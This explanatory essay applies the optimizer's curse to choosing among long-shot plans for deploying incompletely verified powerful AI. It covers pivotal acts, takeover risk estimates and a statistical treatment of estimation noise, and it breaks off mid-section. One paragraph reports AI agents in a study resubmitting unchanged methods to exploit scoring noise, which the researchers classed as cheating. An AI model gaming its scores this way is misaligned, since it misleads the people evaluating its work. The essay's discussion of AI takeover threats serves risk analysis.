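# The optimizer's curse in choosing among long-shot AI safety plans

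## The choice between risky deployment plans

The optimizer's curse is the tendency of the option with the highest estimated value to be worth less than its estimate. It arises when someone estimates the value of several options imperfectly and picks the highest. An option can rank first because it is good or because it was overestimated, and usually both are partly true. Analysts know the effect from company investments and charity rankings. It also bears on the choice between risky deployment plans that some AI researchers expect a developer of very powerful AI to face one day, when the estimates would be little more than educated guesses and there may be no second try.

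An actor, either a company or a government, has a highly capable AI system. It believes that others will soon build equally powerful systems and that one of these will cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. The actor could use its own system to prevent that, but its engineers have not been able to verify that the system will do what they intend, so using it could also cause a catastrophe. A deployment plan here is a plan to use a powerful, incompletely verified AI to prevent a catastrophe from other AI. The actor has n such plans, its analysts estimate each one's chance of success, and it chooses the plan with the highest estimate.

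Suppose that estimate is 10%. The plan is then a long shot, meaning that even its supporters think it will probably fail. They may still favour it if they think catastrophe is nearly certain by default, because they see little to lose and a 10% chance looks far better than what waiting (not deploying now) seems to offer. But this argument depends heavily on the 10% estimate, which the actor singled out because it was the highest on the list.

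### Pivotal acts

The best-known plan of this kind is the pivotal act. *Pivotal act*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend), defines the term as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The definition is deliberately strict so that people don't apply it to any research that might help a little. Arbital illustrates it with a deck of cards in which the aces stand for superintelligences, red for good and black for bad. Raising the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal, but raising the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would not, though it would be highly desirable. One of Arbital's candidates is an AI that copies human researchers into software and runs them very fast, so that they can do decades of alignment research before anyone else builds something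 dangerous.

In arguments about deployment, the term usually means, more narrowly, a single use of powerful AI that stops anyone else from building a dangerous one. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence, argues that humanity needs an act of this sort. He reasons that computing hardware is everywhere and knowledge of the methods keeps spreading, so about two years after the first actor gains the ability to destroy the world, five more will have it. If the leading actors all hold back, they only delay that moment. Building only a weak, safe system would leave everybody else free to carry on, so he concludes that someone must use an AI strong enough to stop them. His usual example is an AI that destroys all the world's GPUs, the chips on which AI systems run, which he offers as a rough gauge of the power required and not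 as a proposal. An AI that powerful could also kill everybody if its makers got its goals wrong.

The step about holding back is the most open to dispute. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) recommends a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. That too is only a postponement, but ten years of safety research might change the actor's options. Someone who accepts every step of Yudkowsky's argument, however, has no safe plan to choose.

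Yudkowsky would accept a powerful AI that carries out a pivotal task with a "less than fifty percent" chance "of killing more than one billion people". He says this to show that he thinks current methods fail to meet even a very low standard. He also thinks that a team able to get the risk clearly below certain death for everyone could probably get it below 5% with slightly more effort. If he is right about that, few AI systems carry a middling risk because most are either nearly hopeless or fairly safe. A middling estimate then mostly reflects the actor's uncertainty about which kind they have.

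Yudkowsky's threshold also covers only part of what the actor needs to know. A plan succeeds if the AI does not itself cause a catastrophe and the act then stops everybody else. If the chance of the first is 50%, and the chance of the second, given the first, is 20%, the plan's success probability s is 10%. A plan can therefore meet Yudkowsky's threshold and still be a long shot, and analysts can misestimate either probability.

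Both factors omit some costs. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, a reply to the idea of the pivotal act, objects to a single lab planning to carry out such an act alone, because the plan would harm relations between labs and militaries. It favors having many institutions bring about the same outcome together, though it admits that the coordination would be very difficult. If the objection is sound, merely holding the plan causes some harm before deployment. An estimate that starts at deployment omits that harm for every go-it-alone plan on the list.

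### Plans with numbers attached

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) described five strategies for getting through the arrival of advanced AI, Plans A to E, and estimated the risk of an AI takeover under each. Plan A assumes strong international cooperation, which allows ten years for safety work, and carries an estimated risk of 7%. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years. Plan C relies on a leading company that uses its lead of two to nine months to work on the problem. Plan D has only a small team inside a company, with little backing and limited computing power. Under Plan E, hardly anybody is trying, and the estimated risk is 75%.

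The plan letters mainly stand for different levels of political will, and each figure is an estimate of the risk at that level. A company can't choose the 7% plan over the 75% plan, because it can't decide whether governments will cooperate. Greenblatt therefore recommends putting most effort into Plans C and D, although Plan A has the lowest estimated risk. The optimizer's curse arises when someone chooses an option based on its estimate, but here circumstances largely determine which plan is followed.

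Parikh's *Five plans for navigating the intelligence explosion* describes the conditions that AI governance strategies depend on, without giving probabilities. Dominance by one country requires a long lead or AI that is easy to control. A moratorium requires, among other things, that actors find it hard to defect and develop AI in secret. Hardening society against AI-enabled attacks works only if defences improve faster than attacks do. Estimates of such a plan's success usually assume that its conditions hold, so before comparing plans the actor has to allow for the chance that they don't. If a plan would work 40% of the time in a situation that has a 10% chance of arising, that situation adds 4 percentage points to the plan's overall chance of success.

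A supplement to *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, comes closer to offering a real set of options. It is a roadmap for a responsible company in the position of Plan C, one to twelve months ahead of its rivals and with leaders willing to slow down for several months. The ideas come from Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, who call it a very rough draft. The company develops its AIs until they could take over nearly all AI research and safety work. It then pauses and uses most of its lead to make them trustworthy. After that, it hands the management of further development to the AIs.

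Greenblatt and Larsen are frank about the odds. They call a takeover by misaligned AI arguably the likeliest outcome of their own plan, and they would have the company go ahead in some situations of substantial risk because the risk from others is higher. That is the reasoning of the long shot, from people who have worked the plan out in detail. If things go well, they see four ways for it to end:

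- The company solves alignment and its rivals adopt the solution, which they will do only if it is cheap enough.
- The company outruns all its rivals.
- Regulation or an agreement holds the rivals back.
- The company stops them by sabotage.

By that stage the AIs would be making the strategic decisions, so the company would have to decide earlier how long to pause and whether to hand over at all. The roadmap has other options for a company that expects alignment to be very hard, such as emulating human brains in software so that human minds can work at the speed of AI, or giving up the lead and putting everything into safety research. These are options for one actor in one political situation. An actor who has to choose between them will estimate each one's chances, formally or informally, and tend to favor the one with the highest estimate.

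### The probability of something that happens once

A deployment plan runs only once, and success and failure are both compatible with an estimated 10% chance of success, so it isn't obvious what it would mean for the estimate to be too high. *The optimizer's curse and how to beat it* (Muehlhauser, 2011) takes a standard from earlier work in decision analysis. An option's "true" expected value is the one you would calculate with unlimited time, money and computing power. An executive with three months and $50,000 can only approximate it.

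For a deployment plan, the true success probability is the one an evaluator would assign after unlimited time and analysis. The actor has a noisy estimate of it, since the analysts may have missed a way for the plan to fail, given too much weight to a clever argument, or run out of time.

The definition of a plan's true probability allows unlimited effort for thinking about the evidence at hand but not for collecting more, so it omits Muehlhauser's unlimited money. Whether an AI system will turn on its makers may already be a settled fact about that system, and an evaluator who could run any experiment might discover it. The true probability of many plans would then be close to 0 or 1, which would not be useful to an actor who can't run those experiments.

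Small probabilities are awkward to do error arithmetic with. If analysts can be off by three percentage points either way, a true 2% might come out as 5% or as minus 1%, and the second is nonsense. Mistakes about small chances tend to be mistakes by a factor. One analyst says 1%, another says 4%, and each is off by a factor of two. A convenient scale for errors of this sort is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds:

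log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 2% means odds of 1 to 49, and the natural logarithm of 1/49 gives log-odds of −3.89. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, or log-odds of −2.20, and a probability of 50% has log-odds of zero. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, and doubling the odds always adds 0.69. Going from 2% to 10% adds 1.69, which corresponds to multiplying the odds by about 5.4. A log-odds value x converts back to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

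Whether an estimate is unbiased depends on the scale used to measure its error. Suppose a plan has a true 2% chance of success, and an analyst's estimate is equally likely to be one unit too high or one unit too low in log-odds. The errors average zero in log-odds, but the two possible estimates are about 5.3% and 0.7%, which average 3%, or 1.5 times the true chance. From here on, "unbiased" means that errors average zero in log-odds.

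### Why the top estimate disappoints

Even if the analysts favour no plan and overestimate as often as they underestimate, the highest of their estimates will still be too high on average.

Consider a homeowner who needs a new roof, pays by the day, and asks three builders how long the job will take. Each of them would in fact need 20 days. Their honest guesses are 17, 20 and 23. The guesses are right on average, but the homeowner hires the builder who guessed 17, and pays for 20. Nobody lied, and nobody was especially bad at estimating. Picking the most attractive guess was enough to pick the luckiest error. (Had the builders offered a fixed price, the loss would have fallen on the one who won the job. Economists call that the winner's curse.)

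K. C. Brown pointed out the effect in 1974 in companies' revenue estimates for capital investments, and J. Richard Harrison and James March described it in 1984 as "postdecision surprise". Smith and Winkler's *The optimizer's curse* (2006) gave the effect its present name and showed that the chosen option should be expected to fall short of its estimated value even when every estimate is unbiased. Muehlhauser's September 2011 post brought it into debates on AI risk, using the example of a charity evaluator who doubts an analysis that assigns astronomical value to reducing existential risk from AI.

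When the options differ in true value, estimation errors can also make a worse one rank first. The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), imagines one charity programme that would save 350 lives and another that would save 400. An evaluator overestimates the first by 100 and the second by 10, giving estimates of 450 and 410. The evaluator funds the first and expects it to save 450 lives, but it saves 350. Funding the second would have saved 50 more lives, and the other 50 lives of the shortfall could not have been saved by either programme.

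These are separate harms, and the term "optimizer's curse" refers to the inflated expectation. Gelman (2026) stresses in *The optimizer's curse* that the curse does not mean the optimizer decides badly. If the analysts know nothing else to tell the plans apart and can judge them all equally well, the plan with the highest estimate is still the best bet. If some plans are much harder to judge than others, the ranking suffers too, because plans with large overestimates are more likely to rank first. Refusing to use numbers does not avoid the problem, since a gut feeling about which plan is most promising is also a ranking with errors in it, and titotal expects relying on it to make matters worse.

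This actor can decline every plan on the list, and whether a long shot is worth taking depends on its actual chance of success. An inflated estimate of that chance might be acceptable if the actor had to pick one of the plans.

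## How far the top-scoring plan is overestimated

The actor therefore needs to know how large the overestimate is. That depends on how many plans it compared, how noisy its estimates are and how much the plans differ in true value. If the estimates are unbiased, the highest one cannot be too low on average, whatever the distribution of the errors.

### The proof

Smith and Winkler proved this in 2006, and *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives the argument in a few lines. The top plan is the one with the highest estimate, and the best plan is the one with the highest true value, which may be a different plan. The argument assumes that the error in each plan's estimate would average zero if analysts assessed the plan from scratch many times.

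1. Start with the overestimate, which is the top plan's estimate minus its own true value. Replace that true value with the best plan's. The best plan is worth at least as much, so the difference either shrinks or stays the same.
2. Now replace the top plan's estimate with the best plan's estimate. No estimate is higher than the top plan's, so again the difference shrinks or stays the same.
3. What remains is the best plan's estimate minus the best plan's true value. The best plan is the best whatever the analysts think of it, so selection has not touched this error, and it averages zero.

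In symbols:

estimate(top) − true(top) ≥ estimate(top) − true(best) ≥ estimate(best) − true(best)

The right-hand side averages zero, so the left-hand side averages zero or more. The errors need not be normal, independent or equally large. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*, add that the average overestimate is positive unless the top-scoring plan is certain to be the best one. An actor who picked plans alphabetically would also have an average error of zero, but would get worse plans.

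People sometimes mistake the middle expression in that chain for the overestimate. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on choosing between treatments in randomized experiments, separates the two. One measure compares the winner's estimate with the winner's own true value, and the other compares that estimate with the value of the truly best option. An actor about to deploy a plan needs the first measure, because it will get the results of the plan it picked. The second is never larger than the first and is usually smaller.

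### Three alternatives, and a correction

In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, three alternatives are all worth zero, and their estimates are independent and normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, which is all overestimate because the true value is zero. The average overestimate is proportional to the standard deviation, so it would be about 17 days if the standard deviation were 20 days, or about $2.5 million if it were $3 million.

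Equal true values are in one sense the worst case, because nothing but luck can put one alternative ahead. Smith and Winkler therefore also simulated three alternatives worth −Δ, 0 and +Δ, with the same noise. As the separation Δ grows, the best alternative wins more often and the overestimate falls. But the figures they printed for this in 2006 were wrong, and Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) replaced them after a consultant, Tim Nieman, had spotted the problem. These are some of the old and new values:

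| Separation Δ | Overestimate as first printed | Corrected overestimate | Chance that the best alternative wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The correction mentions only an error in the simulation model, but the old figures match a different measure, the winner's estimate minus the best alternative's value. At a separation of 1.0, the highest estimate averages about 1.22 and the best alternative is worth 1.0, which gives the 0.22 first printed. However, another alternative has the highest estimate 27% of the time, so the chosen one is worth only about 0.68 on average and is overestimated by about 0.54.

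The old figures still circulate, and Ben-Haim's notes reproduce them twelve years after the correction. Nearly two thirds of the curse remains when the options lie one standard deviation apart, but anyone who relies on the old figures will think it has mostly gone.

### More plans, higher maximum

With ten equally good plans, the highest estimate falls below the true value only if all ten estimates do. If the errors are independent and each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, the chance of that is 1 in 1,024, and it halves with each plan added to the list.

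The quantity needed is the expected maximum d, the average of the highest of n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the integral behind it:

d = n ∫ x · Φ(x)^(n−1) · φ(x) dx

Here φ(x) is the density of the normal distribution at x, and Φ(x) is the chance that a single draw falls below x. For x to be the maximum, one draw has to land at x and the other n − 1 have to fall below it, and any of the n draws can be the highest. The integral has no simple solution for general n, so people look up the values. A table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives 0.56 for two draws, 0.85 for three, 1.54 for ten, 2.04 for thirty and 2.51 for a hundred.

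The growth in d slows quickly as options are added. Going from one option to three adds 0.85, and going from thirty to a hundred adds less than 0.5. Even ten billion options give a d of only about 6.4. A short list therefore offers little protection against overestimation, because the first few added options raise d the most.

### Ten plans with a chance of about 2%

In the running example, suppose the true success probabilities of deployment plans, in log-odds, follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ. This distribution is the prior, or what one would expect of such a plan before assessing it. The analysts' estimate of a plan is its true log-odds plus a plan-specific error, which is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ.

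Since the real differences and the errors are independent, their variances add, and the estimates have a standard deviation of √(σ² + τ²). The highest of n estimates lies on average d times that distance above the centre:

average top estimate = m + d·√(σ² + τ²)

Part of the top plan's lead is merit and part is luck. With normal distributions the lead divides, on average, in proportion to the two variances, so the share σ²/(σ² + τ²) is error. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on using AI agents to improve prompts, makes the same division to work out how much of each winning variant's measured gain was real. It finds that the discount is large when the noise exceeds the real spread between variants. Multiplying the lead by the share that is error gives the overestimate in log-odds:

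overestimate = d·σ² / √(σ² + τ²)

If the plans are all equally good, τ is zero and the formula reduces to d·σ, which is Smith and Winkler's first case.

Suppose the actor now has ten plans, with a prior centre of 2%, τ = 0.5 and σ = 1. A τ of 0.5 means about two thirds of such plans have a true chance of success between 1.2% and 3.3%. A σ of 1 means a plan with a true chance of 2% gets an estimate between 0.7% and 5.3% about two thirds of the time. These numbers are illustrative, and the next section covers realistic values of σ.

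The estimates have a standard deviation of √1.25, or 1.118, in log-odds. With ten plans, the highest estimate is on average 1.54 standard deviations (d) above the centre, which is 1.72 in log-odds. The centre is −3.89, so the top estimate is −2.17, or a probability of about 10%. Four fifths of the 1.72 lead is error (1.38) and one fifth is merit (0.34). The top plan's true log-odds are therefore about −3.55, which is a probability of 2.8%.

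The top-scoring plan has an estimated 10% chance of success, but its actual chance is about 3%, so the estimated odds are too high by a factor of four (e^1.38). This happens even though no analyst was biased or careless. Although any given plan on the list is as likely to be underestimated as overestimated, the top plan is overestimated about 98% of the time.

The noise also keeps the actor from telling which of ten such plans is truly best, and that plan has about a 4.2% chance of success. Correcting the top-scoring plan's estimate from 10% to 3% makes the actor's expectations accurate but doesn't help the actor find the best plan.

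With the same prior and the same noise, a longer list changes the estimate far more than the plan:

| Number of plans n | Expected maximum d | Top plan's estimate | Its true chance | Odds too high by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 5.0% | 2.4% | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10% | 2.8% | 4.0 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 17% | 3.1% | 6.2 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 25% | 3.5% | 9.4 |

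Choosing from a hundred plans instead of ten gets the actor a slightly better plan, but the top estimate rises from 10% to 25%. Anyone who looked only at that estimate would conclude that thinking up more plans had more than doubled humanity's chances.

More noise in the analysts' estimates raises the top-scoring plan's estimated chance of success but lowers its true chance. If σ is 0.5 instead of 1, the top-scoring of the ten plans has an estimated chance of 5.7% and a true chance of 3.4%. If σ is 2, the estimate is 33% and the true chance is 2.4%.

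### A bias that needs no selection

The percentages above come from averaging log-odds and converting the average to a probability. Averaging the probabilities themselves gives higher figures even when nobody selects the top-scoring plan, because for a long shot, an upward error in log-odds raises the probability by more than an equal downward error lowers it.

In the running example, an actor who picked one of the ten plans at random would see an average estimate of 3.4%, although the plans' true chances average 2.2%. This gap of 1.2 points exists without any selection. An actor who picks the top-scoring plan sees an average estimate of about 12%, although that plan's true chance averages 3.1%. Most, but not all, of this gap of about 9 points is therefore due to the optimizer's curse.

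The two effects need different corrections. The overestimate that occurs without selection depends only on the noise, not on the number of plans. It also arises when an actor pools several analysts' opinions by averaging their probabilities. Averaging their log-odds instead removes this overestimate if the errors are symmetric on that scale, but it doesn't correct the overestimate that comes from selecting the top-scoring plan.

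### Which plans count

To look up d, the actor has to know n, the number of estimates that had a chance to rank first. This is often different from the number of plans on the final list.

Suppose the staff roughly assess thirty plans and show the leadership the three with the best estimated prospects. For a list of three, the leadership looks up a d of 0.85 and expects the top plan's odds to be too high by a factor of two. The factor is actually about six, because the plan was the highest of thirty. The discarded drafts count because they were dropped for their lower estimates. A draft dropped for an unrelated reason, such as needing hardware that doesn't exist, doesn't count because it could never have been chosen. If a second team then assesses the three finalists without seeing the first estimates, its errors are new, so the earlier selection from thirty doesn't inflate its estimates.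 Picking the highest of the three new estimates still leads to some overestimation.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods to reduce faults such as deception and sycophancy in small language models. The agents' best method scored higher than the best idea from experienced human researchers on every fault where the two could be compared. But the agents' best was chosen from roughly 150 scored methods, while the humans had supplied 30 ideas for seven faults, or about four per fault. Chen and colleagues point out that taking the maximum of noisy scores biases the result upwards. If all the methods had been equally good and the scoring errors independent, the agents' best score would have been too high by 2.65 standard deviations of the noise and the humans' by about 1.03. The real inflation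 must be smaller, because the methods did differ. It still favours the agents, and the humans also couldn't revise their ideas, so Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison. The agents' methods also did well in a behavioural audit that wasn't used to choose them, which is better evidence that the improvement was real.

Some of the agents raised n by resubmitting an unchanged method, so that noise in the scoring might give it a better result. Chen and colleagues classed this as cheating and excluded it, along with other rule-breaking, from their results. Resubmission is Smith and Winkler's worst case, because the true value is the same every time. The best score from ten submissions of one method is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations too high.

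A government can do the same thing without intending to cheat. If a minister sends a plan back to the analysts three times because the figures look too gloomy, and then uses the most hopeful of the four assessments, n is 4 even though there is only one plan.

Choices within a plan can also cause overestimation. Gelman's post *The optimizer's curse* describes a decision tree with two options at each of many branches. An analyst who picks the better-looking option at every branch and adds up the estimates for the options picked overestimates the value of the whole tree. Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap has such branches, including how long to pause and whether to hand over to the AIs.

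Suppose a plan has four such choices between two equally good options, and each option's estimate has an independent error of 0.5 in log-odds. If the contributions add up, the finished plan's estimate is too high by 4 × 0.56 × 0.5, or about 1.1. The four choices allow sixteen versions of the plan, but the overestimate is smaller than the almost 1.8 expected from sixteen unrelated plans with the same total error, because versions that share parts also share the errors in those parts.

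### Near-duplicates

The same goes for any family of similar plans. Ten variants of a scheme to shut down rival AI projects will depend on much the same assumptions, so if the analysts overrate one variant, they will probably overrate the others.

Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good alternatives, each equally likely to get an estimate that is too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the chooser then picks an overestimated alternative. Averaged over all cases, the chosen alternative is overestimated by half the fixed amount. If the errors always go the same way, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the average overestimate is zero.

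For normal errors there is an exact formula. Let the errors of any two variants have correlation ρ, and let the variants be equally good. Each variant's error can then be written as a part common to the whole family plus a part of its own:

error = σ·√ρ · (common draw) + σ·√(1 − ρ) · (own draw)

The common draw is the same number for every variant, so it can be taken outside the maximum. A lemma in *The graph alignment problem* (2024), a work of mathematics, takes this step. The common part averages zero and only the variants' own parts compete, so the overestimate is:

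d·σ·√(1 − ρ)

With a correlation of 0.75, √(1 − 0.75) is one half, so ten variants produce an overestimate of 0.77σ, slightly less than three unrelated plans would. With a correlation of 0.9, the overestimate is 0.49σ, less than two unrelated plans would produce.

A realistic list will often include several families of related plans. If it has two ideas with five variants each, the estimation errors might have a correlation of 0.75 within each family and none between families. The top-scoring plan is then overestimated by about 1.1σ if all ten are equally good, which is what four or five unrelated plans would give. The error shared by a family cancels when its members are compared with one another, but it still affects which family the top-scoring plan comes from.

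Adding variants of plans already on the list therefore inflates the top estimate less than adding new ideas would. It also does less good, because a search is worthwhile only when the plans really differ, and near-duplicates differ very little.

### Searching until a plan looks good enough

The actor might deploy the first plan it devises that meets a standard, such as at least a 10% chance of success, rather than choose from a fixed list. Marks (2013), in *The Satisficer's Curse*, shows that this procedure also overvalues the chosen plan. He calls the satisficer's curse the most general of these curses, since it arises whenever someone accepts an uncertain prospect because its estimate exceeds a threshold.

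In the running example, 10% is 1.69 above the prior centre in log-odds, or 1.52 standard deviations of the estimates. A normally distributed estimate is that high 6.5% of the time. The actor will therefore assess about 15 plans on average to find one that passes, and half of all such searches end by the eleventh plan. The passing plan's estimate is typically about 15%. As before, error accounts for four fifths of the log-odds gap between the estimate and the prior centre, so the plan's true chance of success is about 3%.

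Only about one plan in 3,000 has a true chance of 10% or more, yet one in 15 gets an estimate that high, so nearly all the plans that meet the 10% standard do so because their chances are overestimated. A stricter standard helps less than one would hope. If the actor insists on an estimate of at least 20%, it will go through about 80 plans to find one that passes, and that plan will have an estimated chance of 27% and a true chance of 3.5%.

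In this model, a plan that passes on the first attempt is overestimated by as much, on average, as one that passes on the fortieth, because each plan faces the same bar with the same noise. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) simulated 10,000 experiments with normal effects and normal noise, and selected those whose results passed a threshold. Taken at face value, the selected results were too high on average. This bias came entirely from the selection, and the Bayesian correction described in a later section removed it.

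The number of plans tried before one passes does matter to an actor who is unsure of the prior. If the first plan passes, plans of this kind may be better than the actor assumed, while forty failures in a row suggest they are worse. But an actor under pressure to find a plan is more likely to remember the one that passed than how many failed.

### Errors that affect every plan

Plan-specific errors affect which plan scores highest, but a shared error that shifts every estimate by the same amount leaves their order unchanged.

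Suppose the analysts in the running example think their AI system is more honest than it is, and that this raises their estimated log-odds for all ten plans by 1. The same plan still scores highest, and its true chance is still 2.8%, but its estimate is now about 24% instead of 10%. If they had been too suspicious of the system by the same amount, the estimate would have been 4%. In both cases, selection adds 1.38 to the plan's estimated log-odds.

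Smith and Winkler point out that different strategies for developing a new product may all rest on the same estimated probability that the technology works, and different ways to develop an oil field may rest on the same estimate of how much oil there is. Many AI deployment plans similarly share an estimate of the chance that the system won't turn on its makers. This chance multiplies each plan's probability of success, and when those probabilities are small, multiplying them by a common factor adds nearly the same amount to every plan's log-odds. For example, doubling the probability adds 0.71 to the log-odds of a plan at 2% and 0.74 to those of a plan at 4%.

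However, an error is shared only if the plans depend equally on what the analysts got wrong. A plan to emulate human brains may require far less trust in the AI than a plan to hand over AI research to it. If the analysts trust the AI too much, they will overrate the second plan much more than the first, which affects the ranking. When a list includes such different plans, part of what looks like shared error should be counted in σ.

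Pessimism about every plan can offset the curse. In the running example, the analysts would have to underestimate every plan's odds by a factor of four for the top estimate to be right on average. Their estimate of a randomly chosen plan would then be far too low, and the same pessimism would not be enough if the list grew to thirty plans.

Vilkkumaa and Liesiö calculated how much of the disappointment comes from a general bias in the estimates and how much from selection. If estimates are half a standard deviation too high on average and there is only one option, all of it comes from the general bias. With ten equally good options, the total overestimate is 2.04 standard deviations, of which selection accounts for 1.54, or 75%. They then applied a model of this kind to 5,610 decisions on transport infrastructure projects made between 2000 and 2014, each with 1 to 33 alternatives. The chosen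 projects exceeded their estimated costs by $2.77 billion in total. About 24% of that came from estimates that were too low in general, and the rest came from choosing the alternatives that looked cheapest. They also warn that an analyst who studies only the chosen projects, as is common, will attribute too much of the overrun to general optimism.

The division could well be different for deployment plans. Transport agencies can detect a general bias from thousands of finished projects, but nobody has a record of finished pivotal acts. An error shared by all the plans could therefore be large and go unnoticed, because comparing the plans with one another would not reveal it. The error would matter when the actor compares the top plan with waiting, because waiting may not depend on the same mistaken assumption.

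## Measuring the noise in estimates of success

The running example assumed a σ of 1. The actor has no past deployments to check that figure against, but can have several people assess the same plans independently. If their estimates for one plan range from 0.3% to 15%, at least some must be far off, and the spread indicates how large the errors are.

### Several evaluators, the same plans

Each evaluator gets the same written plans and the same evidence, works alone, and gives every plan a probability of success. Evaluators should write very small chances as "1 in 500" or the like, because an estimate of zero has no log-odds. The actor then treats each score, in log-odds, as a sum:

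score = overall average + plan effect + evaluator effect + remainder

The plan effect is how much better or worse than average the evaluators as a group find the plan. The evaluator effect is one person's general optimism or pessimism, a form of shared error. The remainder is what these two effects don't explain, such as one evaluator's liking for one plan. The standard deviation of the remainder is the estimate of σ.

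Here are made-up scores from three evaluators for four plans, with the probabilities in brackets:

| Plan | Evaluator A | Evaluator B | Evaluator C | Plan average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.1 (4.3%) | −2.1 (11%) | −4.1 (1.6%) | −3.1 |
| 2 | −1.7 (15%) | −3.7 (2.4%) | −5.7 (0.3%) | −3.7 |
| 3 | −3.3 (3.6%) | −5.3 (0.5%) | −4.3 (1.3%) | −4.3 |
| 4 | −3.9 (2.0%) | −4.9 (0.7%) | −5.9 (0.3%) | −4.9 |
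| Evaluator average | −3.0 | −4.0 | −5.0 | −4.0 |

A's scores are on average 1 above the overall average. If the evaluators differed only in general optimism, A would score plan 2 at −2.7, which is 1 above that plan's average. A's actual score is −1.7, so the remainder is +1. On plan 4 all three remainders are zero, so the evaluators differ only because A is more optimistic than B, and B more than C. Of the twelve remainders in the table, six are +1 or −1 and the other six are zero.

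The variances follow from this:

1. The squared remainders add up to 6. The actor divides by (4 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 6 and not by twelve, because the averages came from the same scores and only six of the remainders are free to vary. The plan-specific variance is 1, so σ is 1.
2. The evaluator averages (−3, −4 and −5) have a variance of 1. Each covers four plans, so the remainders alone would produce a variance of 1/4. That leaves 0.75 for shared error, a standard deviation of 0.87.
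3. The plan averages have a variance of 0.6. Each covers three evaluators, so the remainders account for 1/3. That leaves 0.27 for differences between plans, a standard deviation of 0.52.

If A decided alone, A would deploy plan 2 and expect a 15% chance of success. B and C would both choose plan 1, but B gives it an 11% chance and C gives it 1.6%.

The σ of 1 measures the error in a single evaluator's score. If an actor ranks the plans by the average of all three evaluators' scores, σ falls to 1/√3, or 0.58, as long as the evaluators' errors are independent. The remainder also includes some favouritism. For example, if an evaluator who devised plan 2 overrates it, the excess appears in the remainder, provided that other people have scored the plan too.

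A table this small gives only a rough estimate of σ. With six degrees of freedom, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 2.2, and the actor couldn't rule out that the four plans are equally good. Using ten plans and five evaluators would narrow the interval to about 0.8 to 1.3. That would take fifty assessments, which is a lot of work but reasonable for a decision of this size.

### Scoring again after a delay

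The remainder mixes two kinds of error. A may have a settled view that plan 2 is better than the others think, or A may have been in a good mood when scoring it. To separate them, the actor asks A to score the same plans again some weeks later, with the same evidence and without looking up the earlier scores.

Suppose A scores the four plans a second time, and the scores change by +1.1, −0.1, +0.7 and −0.5. The average change of +0.3 is a shift in A's general mood and doesn't affect the ranking. The changes have a variance of 0.53. Each change contains the momentary error of both occasions, so the actor halves the variance to get 0.27. If A is typical, about a quarter of the plan-specific variance of 1 is momentary, and the rest is stable disagreement between people. The actor can reduce the momentary part by asking A again and averaging the answers, but needs more evaluators to reduce the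 rest.

Momentary error is probably not small in this field. AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, a collection of published figures from people working on AI safety, notes that many of them warn, for instance, that their probability varies from day to day or was a very quick guess. The delay between repeated estimates needs care, because after a week evaluators may remember what they wrote, which makes them look steadier than they are, and after a year they may have learned something. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith put the risk of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at 5% in 2021 and at more than 10% in 2022, a rise of at least 0.75 in log-odds. But he was revising his view, so the rise doesn't measure momentary error.

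### Mistakes that everyone makes

Neither design can detect an error that all the evaluators make about the same plan. Suppose they have all read the same persuasive but mistaken paper on emulating human brains. They all overrate the brain emulation plan, its average goes up, and the actor mistakes the increase for merit. The scores in the table would look the same whether plan 1 really is better or all three evaluators have overrated it. Scoring twice doesn't help either, since the evaluators will probably make the same mistake again.

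The error can be large. Suppose ten plans differ in true merit with a variance of 0.25, mistakes that evaluators share about particular plans add another 0.25, and the remaining noise in each evaluator's estimates has a variance of 1. The actor sees a plan variance of 0.5 and attributes all of it to merit. If it ranks the plans by the average of five evaluators' estimates, it will attribute 71% of the top plan's lead to merit, when the right figure is 36%. It will think the plan's estimated odds of success are too high by a factor of 1.4, when they are too high by a factor of 2.3. With a hundred evaluators, averaging removes nearly all the remaining noise, and the actor will attribute 98% of the lead to merit, when the right figure is 49%.

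A scoring exercise therefore gives a lower limit for σ and an upper limit for τ. The actor can tighten these limits by recruiting evaluators who have different training and don't all work for the same company or rely on the same briefing. Some of the mistakes that evaluators would otherwise share then show up as disagreement, which makes the measured σ larger and more accurate.

### Agreement about research proposals

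There seem to be no published scores of this kind for deployment plans. The closest data are for AI safety research proposals, which are also plans whose results nobody has seen yet. To test whether AI models can judge such proposals, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) first had to measure how much human experts agree about them. Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They rated alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their ratings.

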